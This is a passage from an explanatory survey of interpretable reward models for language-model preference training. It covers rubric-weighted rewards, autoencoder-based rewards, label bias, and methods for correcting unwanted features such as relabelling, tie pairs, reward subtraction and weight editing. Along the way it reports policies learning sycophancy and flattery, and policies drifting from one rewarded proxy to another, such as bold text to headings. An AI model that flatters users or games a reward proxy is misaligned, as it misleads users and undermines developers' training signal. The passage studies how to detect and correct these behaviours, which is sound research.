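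This is partly because none of the reward's criteria records which gender a recommendation favours. If recommending nursing scores higher on warmth, biased labels could raise the weight on warmth, but that would favour nursing for Michael as well as for Ashley. The reward can pass on the stereotype only if the judge scores the same recommendation differently on some criterion depending on the name. That could happen if the judge itself stereotypes, for instance by rating nursing as better suited to Ashley's situation than to Michael's.

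The comparison isn't quite fair, however. The neural models were fine-tuned only on 400 job pairs, while the rubric-based reward used 200 of those pairs and about 600 rankings from the other three settings, which had no injected bias. Since the same 89 weights had to fit all of them, the clean rankings may have limited how far the biased ones could move the weights. Training the neural models on the same mixture would show how much of the difference comes from the criteria.

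All the candidate responses existed before Gaebler and colleagues changed any weights, so a policy could learn only from that pool. Reinforcement learning lets a policy search for new responses, and it could find ones that a judge scores wrongly or that are bad in ways no criterion covers. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They also adjusted only a few of the 89 weights, so the others may be harder to control.

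### Learning the features first and naming them later

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid writing a list at all. Their design, SARM, puts a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model:

1. Train the autoencoder on a language model's activations at the ends of sentences in ordinary web text, taken from halfway through the network.
2. Remove the second half of the network. Keep the encoder fixed and connect its units to a single output, with one weight per unit.
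3. Train the weights and the remaining layers on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry objective.
4. Show GPT-4o the passages that activate each unit and ask it for a description.

The reward is still a weighted sum of units, but the units are not named until the last step. The largest version has about 65,000 units, of which 192 can be active for a response. *SparseRM* also starts from autoencoder features but passes them through a small neural network, so no feature has a single weight that a developer could read or change.

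SARM's 4.3-billion-parameter version averaged 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model nearly twice the size, and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. It scored lower than Skywork on factuality (68.5 against 69.7) and safety (91.3 against 94.2), and most of its lead came from the part of the test in which several answers are equally correct. The smaller versions averaged 62.5 and 64.2. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the large version's score fell to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features probably helped.

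They also showed that the weights can be edited. Multiplying the weight of one safety-related unit raised the rewards of good responses to safety prompts and barely changed other rewards.

The names are less reliable. GPT-4o described one unit with a positive weight as being about communication, privacy and ethics. The unit activates on a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who increased this weight to encourage ethical answers might get more polite endings. SARM's descriptions may be wrong because they are written after the units are learned, whereas a developer who starts with a written criterion can check whether the judge follows it. Even with perfect descriptions, an explanation with up to 192 parts would be hard to follow.

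### Keeping bias out and leaving reasons out

SARM's many units can represent reasons that nobody thought to list, but also unwanted biases. A short list of criteria can keep out those biases, but it can also miss those reasons. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measured this trade-off outside language-model training, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as correct and created biased labels by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting b for women.

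They predicted the biased labels in two ways. One used embeddings of the application documents, about 1,000 numbers in all. The other used 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as calculus grades and the strength of recommendation letters. To measure bias, they changed the signs of gender in an application and compared the two predictions. The expected difference, male version minus female version, is

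baseline + 2b × (how much the change alters the estimated probability that the applicant is a man).

For the embeddings, the baseline was −0.67 and the probability changed by 91 percentage points. At b = 1, the same applicant would score −0.67 + 2 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points, higher as a man. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues from the documents didn't fully solve the problem, because a model could still predict gender from the new embeddings with an AUC of 0.81. The 396 measures barely changed with the applicant's gender, so the difference stayed near zero however biased the labels were.

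The model using embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately, but the model using the listed measures predicted the original scores more accurately. A developer who judged the two models by accuracy on the available labels would have picked the worse one. A model given both sets of inputs also predicted the original scores less accurately than the model using the listed measures alone.

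This worked because the list was nearly complete. Isley and colleagues developed it with the admissions staff, who scored applicants almost entirely on the items on it. Nobody has a comparable list of what people want from a chatbot. Even the bank of about 1,000 criteria described earlier had no criterion for whether a response did what the user asked.

Missing features can create bias as well as error. The baseline of −0.67 means that the embedding model favoured women even when the labels had no injected bias. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed relevant information correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a proxy. When they added the 396 measures, the bias almost disappeared.

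Bias can also enter through a legitimate criterion. If women do more public service, labels biased against women may lower the weight on public service.

Accuracy results for chatbots are mixed. Weighted features beat an ordinary reward model in Go and colleagues' small-data comparison, and SARM beat a larger ordinary reward model by 1.8 points. In the earlier regressions, GPT-4's scores on named features nearly matched a large preference model, while autoencoder features fell well short of a reward model. Gaebler and colleagues compared rankings instead of measuring accuracy on human choices. On harmful requests, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with neural reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another, but the correlations for GPT-OSS were only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was lower in the other settings. Gaebler and colleagues point out that more agreement isn't necessarily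 better if the neural models reward sycophancy.

If the weighted features are less accurate than an ordinary reward model, that can mean the list omits a real reason for the preferences or that it excludes a bias in the data. To find out which, a developer can read the pairs that only the ordinary model gets right and ask whether a person would endorse the reason one response was preferred.

### Why a readable weight isn't a cause

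The weights are exact facts about the reward model. If a response's factuality score rises by 1 and nothing else changes, Go and colleagues' reward rises by 0.187. It is tempting to conclude that annotators care about factuality to that degree, but the same comparisons can produce very different weights. These are some of the weights that they fitted to HH-RLHF:

| Feature | Scored by GPT-3.5 | Scored by Flan-T5-XL |
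|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Both columns use the same annotators' choices, and only the model that scored the features differs. Annotators appear to like readability in one column and dislike it in the other. The rank correlation between the two lists of weights is only about 0.27 across all 14 features, although Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent. Most of the features are positively correlated, so small differences in scoring can move weight from one to another. The weights on detail and factuality are more believable because they hardly differ between the columns.

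A missing feature can mislead in the same way. Isley and colleagues discuss a hiring algorithm at Amazon that reportedly penalised CVs containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is that past hiring decisions were biased, but they point out that the penalty could also have appeared with fair decisions if the algorithm lacked job-relevant information that was correlated with gender. The weight would look the same in both cases, but better labels would fix it only if biased decisions were the cause.

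How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to do. Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy may mean that Gemma ranked responses higher for flattery, or that flattering responses had some other quality that raised their ranking. Either way, the reward would have encouraged flattery, so penalising it was reasonable without knowing the cause. A developer who wants to tell people what they prefer, or to reuse a weight in a new rubric, needs stronger evidence, such as people's choices between rewritten responses.

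## Correcting the training signal for an unwanted feature

When a reward is built on named features, a developer can correct a bad weight directly, much as Gaebler and colleagues did with sycophancy. An ordinary reward model has no weight for each named feature, and DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer has to change the pairs, the reward or how they train the policy.

| Correction | What the developer does | What the model can learn about the feature |
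|---|---|---|
| Relabel pairs | Swaps the chosen and rejected responses | The opposite preference |
| Remove pairs or tokens | Leaves them out of training | Nothing from those examples |
| Add balanced pairs or ties | Adds examples in which the feature doesn't predict the label | That the feature doesn't matter |
| Subtract from the reward | Lowers the scores of responses with the feature | A weaker preference, or the opposite one if the penalty is large |
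| Prompt or steer | Brings out the feature by other means during training | That the feature comes from the prompt or the steering |

### Relabelling or removing pairs

Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, exactly one response refuses, and the refusal loses 80 times. A regression gives refusal a weight of log(20 / 80), or −1.39. If the developer removes all 100 pairs, the data contain no evidence about refusals, and the model keeps whatever tendency it already had. If the developer swaps the labels on 60 of the 80 losses, refusals win 80 times and the weight becomes +1.39.

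Movva and colleagues tried relabelling on Chatbot Arena, where their autoencoder had found a strong preference against refusals. They took up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points, which the paper reports as 37%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test stayed within the margin of error.

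Random guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model had learned to score unsafe responses above safe ones. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The swapped pairs also reward refusing in general, so a developer who copies this method should check how the new reward model scores refusals of harmless requests.

The same relabelling changes which language models appear to be best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Chatbot Arena's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which on the usual Elo scale would raise its chance of beating an evenly matched model from 50% to 66%.

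### Adding ties

Developers can also add pairs in which the feature accompanies the worse response, as He and colleagues did with padding and polished language. A gentler correction is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the unwanted feature and have their winner labelled at random. For example, a developer could pair a chosen response with a copy that has the emoji removed. This trains the model to give emoji no weight rather than to penalize them.

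Many ties have almost no effect, because the policy already treats the two versions alike. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, look for the ones that matter:

1. Train a policy with DPO on the ordinary pairs.
2. For each candidate tie, calculate the margin m, which is the gap between the DPO scores of the two versions.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, regardless of which version is ahead.
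4. Start again from the original model and train on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m / 2), where m is the margin. This is 1.52 for a margin of 2 and 0.02 for a margin of 0.2, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. In the hotel task, the model recommended hotels. The right choice depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, also predicted the right choice in training. In the emoji task, the safer response was always right and usually had more emoji. The researchers reversed these accidental patterns in the test data. On the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with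 500 random ones. On the emoji task, it was 68.4% and 59.3%. Using 300 selected ties on the hotel task, or 500 on the emoji task, gave higher accuracy than using 750 random ones.

Moya and colleagues planted the irrelevant features themselves, so they could change those features without affecting the right answer. This is harder with real responses. For example, removing an answer's confident tone may change what it claims, and then the two versions are no longer equally good. The method also assumes that the developer already has a pool of reliable ties and knows how many to use.

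### Subtracting the feature's score

Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0 and a feature score of 1, while response B has a reward of 1.8 and a feature score of 0. A penalty of 0.5 per unit of the feature lowers A's reward to 2.0 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and leaves B's at 1.8, so B now ranks higher. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's chance of being preferred drops from 55% to 43%. Any penalty above 0.2 would have reversed the order, but if A's reward had started at 2.6, a penalty of 0.5 would have left A ahead.

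For DPO, Bhalla and colleagues put the correction in the training formula. If g is the gap between the policy's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, d is the feature difference and λ is the strength of the correction, the probability of the recorded choice becomes

σ(g + λd).

DPO updates the policy more strongly on a pair when this probability is lower. At the start of training g is 0, so without a correction every pair starts at 50%. Suppose λ is 0.5. If only the chosen response has the feature, the probability starts at 62% and the update is weaker. If only the rejected response has it, the probability starts at 38% and the update is stronger. The policy is therefore trained less toward the feature, and the developer drops λd after training. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the feature.

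A prompt can also reduce how much the policy learns an unwanted feature. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction such as "Use plenty of bold text" during training and removes it afterwards. Since the instruction already accounts for the bold text, the policy is less likely to learn to use bold without it. Activation steering replaces the instruction with a change to the model's internal activations that makes the feature more likely during training.

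### Comparing the corrections

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the corrections on five traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. To plant each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in an earlier stage of training to show it. For DPO, they wrote new pairs for 5% of the prompts, with the trait in the chosen response and a neutral rejected response. This had a large effect. On one set of tests, the model discussed goblins in half its responses.

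They then repeated DPO with reward subtraction, inoculation prompting, steering or token filtering, which leaves individual tokens out of training. All of these could substantially reduce the traits, but token filtering was less reliable for the broad ones. The goblin habit depends on a particular word, so a filter can leave that word out. Formality is spread across vocabulary and sentence structure, so filtering out words like "henceforth" still leaves a formal sentence. Overconfidence is partly a lack of hedging, which leaving out tokens can't correct.

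Formatting is easier to locate. Ordinary DPO on the Dolci preference pairs made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, emoji, tables, dashes and horizontal lines. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these features at a time and measured recovery, the share of the increase that the correction undid. For example, if DPO raised the share of responses with tables from 20% to 60%, a correction that lowered it to 40% would have a recovery of 50%, and one that lowered it to 10% would overcorrect, with a recovery of 125%.

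Token filtering and reward subtraction worked best overall and usually caused little loss of accuracy on general tests. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced other kinds too. A simple classifier trained to detect bold text, for instance, partly detected formatting in general. Corrections based on autoencoder features were more specific but weaker, probably because the autoencoder had split bold text into several features and the correction covered only some of them.

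The results for safety were different. DPO on Dolci had made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Reward subtraction was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it worked on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A larger reward correction can push behaviour further in the right direction, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning from bad examples. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering worked better when Bhalla and colleagues applied it to the rejected responses instead of the chosen ones.

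Narrow behaviours were harder to correct. On average, the best method reduced flattery in physics answers, questionable fan fiction, recognition of test questions and invented links, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. General sycophancy was already high before DPO, and few of the pairs clearly encouraged it. Subtracting sycophancy from the reward returned it to roughly its level before DPO, and a larger penalty lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. Correcting preference training may therefore do little to reduce behaviour the model learned earlier.

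### Editing a trained reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, correct a reward model without retraining it. They change only w, the weights that its last layer applies to the model's internal numbers. First they train an autoencoder with units assigned to known attributes, including length, confidence, formatting and sycophancy. They then find the direction C in which the internal numbers tend to move as an attribute increases, and reduce the reward's dependence on it:

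new weights = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the weights no longer respond to movement along C. The λ for each attribute is the one that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. Given a new set of responses, the method selects the attributes that most affect the rewards and applies their edits, without using labels for which responses people preferred.

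These are the average accuracies of five reward models on tests of bias. RRM is an existing method that requires more training.

| Test | Original | Retrained with RRM | Edited with BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The figures come from the version that combines several edits. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edited models scored about at chance, as we would expect if the edits removed a misleading preference for style without adding any ability to recognise quality.

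Editing the reward model also changed the policies trained with it. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the original Mistral-7B reward model, its average response grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, it grew only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the second policy's responses as less sycophantic and slightly higher in quality, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B also gave shorter, less sycophantic responses when trained with the edited reward model, and their quality was nearly the same. But Liu and colleagues ran these experiments with only one reward model, which had gained the most from editing on two of the three tests.

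### Keeping the original mix of preferences

Sometimes a developer accepts a preference but doesn't want training to exaggerate it. Exaggeration can happen in online preference learning, where the policy writes new responses, a reward model or the policy itself picks the better ones, and the policy trains on the results. If the first round slightly favours detailed answers, the second round starts with more of them.

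*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep the mix of preferences the same in every training round. The researchers used GPT-4o to infer why one response was preferred in each of 10,000 pairs, with five options in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. A classifier then predicts which options suit a new prompt, and the method adjusts the predictions to match the original proportions. If conciseness was the main style preference in 30% of the original pairs, the method assigns it to 30% of the new prompts. A language model turns the assigned options into instructions for the policy.

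After four rounds with a Mistral-7B model, the results were:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 |
| Online DPO with a length penalty | 12.19% | 1,689 |
| Online DPO with length regularization | 13.07% | 1,613 |
| Preference feature preservation | 15.24% | 1,187 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to preventing preference bias. But when they assigned the options at random, the average length was 1,211 characters, almost the same as with the full method, so the instructions themselves may have kept the responses short. Matching the original proportions seems more important for quality, since random assignment had a win rate of only 11.58%. The method also preserves GPT-4o's guesses about why annotators made their choices, which may be wrong.

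### How a correction can go wrong

The right penalty depends on how much the feature added to the reward. Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0, and 0.3 of that comes from the feature. Without it, A would have scored 1.7, so response B, at 1.8, is better. Response C also has the feature, and its reward is 2.2. Without the feature it would have scored 1.9, so it is better than B. A penalty of 0.3 keeps C ahead of B, but a penalty of 0.5 lowers C to 1.7 and puts B ahead, because the reward is now biased against the feature.

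If every pair in a test has the unwanted feature in the worse response, the test can't detect overcorrection, because a reward model that penalizes the feature wherever it appears will get a perfect score. A developer also needs pairs in which the better response has the feature, and pairs in which neither response has it. The limit that Liu and colleagues place on lost accuracy also helps, because ordinary preference pairs include some good responses that are long or confident.

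A correction can also remove something people value. Suppose a reward model has one internal number for length, with a weight of 0.4, and another for thoroughness, with a weight of 0.8. Longer responses tend to be more thorough, so the direction associated with length is C = (1, 0.5). With λ = 1, BiasReducer's formula changes the weights to −0.24 and 0.48. The reward no longer rises with length on average, but only because it now penalises length itself and gives thoroughness 40% less weight. Similarly, a developer who penalises agreement to reduce sycophancy may get a less polite policy.

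The policy may also switch to another proxy. Suppose response A's feature is bold text, and a fourth response, D, has headings instead, with a reward of 1.9. After the penalty of 0.5 on bold, D has the highest reward of A, B and D, so training favours headings. This can also happen when a developer refits a reward without the unwanted feature, just as lists took on some of length's weight in LMSYS's regression. Bhalla and colleagues usually found that correcting one kind of formatting reduced the others, so a switch isn't inevitable. But a developer who measures only bold text can't tell whether the policy has switched, so it helps to run the feature search again on responses from the corrected policy.

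### Who decides that a feature is unwanted

None of these methods can determine whether a preference is wrong. Movva and colleagues decided that Chatbot Arena's voters were wrong to reject refusals of toxic requests. Bhalla and colleagues leave the decision to whoever inspects the dataset. BiasReducer automatically selects which attributes to correct based on how much they affect the reward, but people may want some of those effects. Its developers made the main value judgement earlier, when they listed the attributes it could correct.

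Whether a correction is justified depends on where the feature came from. If "chosen" means only that a larger model wrote the response, no annotator asked for that model's habits, so removing them doesn't overrule anyone. If the feature is only a proxy for something people want, the developer should have evidence that people don't care about the feature itself, ideally from their choices between rewritten responses. If annotators do want the feature, the developer is overruling them and needs a reason that doesn't come from the labels. Preventing serious harm to other people is a good reason, so relabelling votes for toxic responses is easier to defend than removing a preference for bullet points.

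Developers have good reason to leave most preferences alone. The labels are often the best evidence a developer has about what people want, and someone who calls a preference for long answers a bias may just prefer short ones. Correcting for style didn't make the French votes agree better with tests of ability. People can disagree even about safety. Movva and colleagues count the preference against responses that avoid sexual content as potentially unsafe, but an adult who asked for a love scene might reasonably prefer a response that doesn't avoid it. A developer who makes many such corrections could end up with a policy that reflects the developer's tastes but is presented as reflecting the public's.

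But a policy trained on the unchanged labels may not reflect people's preferences. Training can exaggerate a mild preference, and a single reward model can't match the preferences of annotators who disagree. To handle disagreement, Movva and colleagues suggest fitting weights to each person. They estimated general weights from the less active half of Community Alignment's annotators, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the others to adjust that person's weight on prose or lists. This improved the AUC on the person's other choices by up to 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, the gains were larger if they chose those whose responses differed most in their use of prose or lists.

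The improvement is small, but it comes from changing a single weight that the developer can identify. Movva and colleagues chose formatting because people disagree about it and there is little risk in giving each person what they like. They advise more caution with political views, where personal weights could lead to people seeing only answers they already agree with. When deciding what to correct, developers could likewise leave harmless matters of taste to users.
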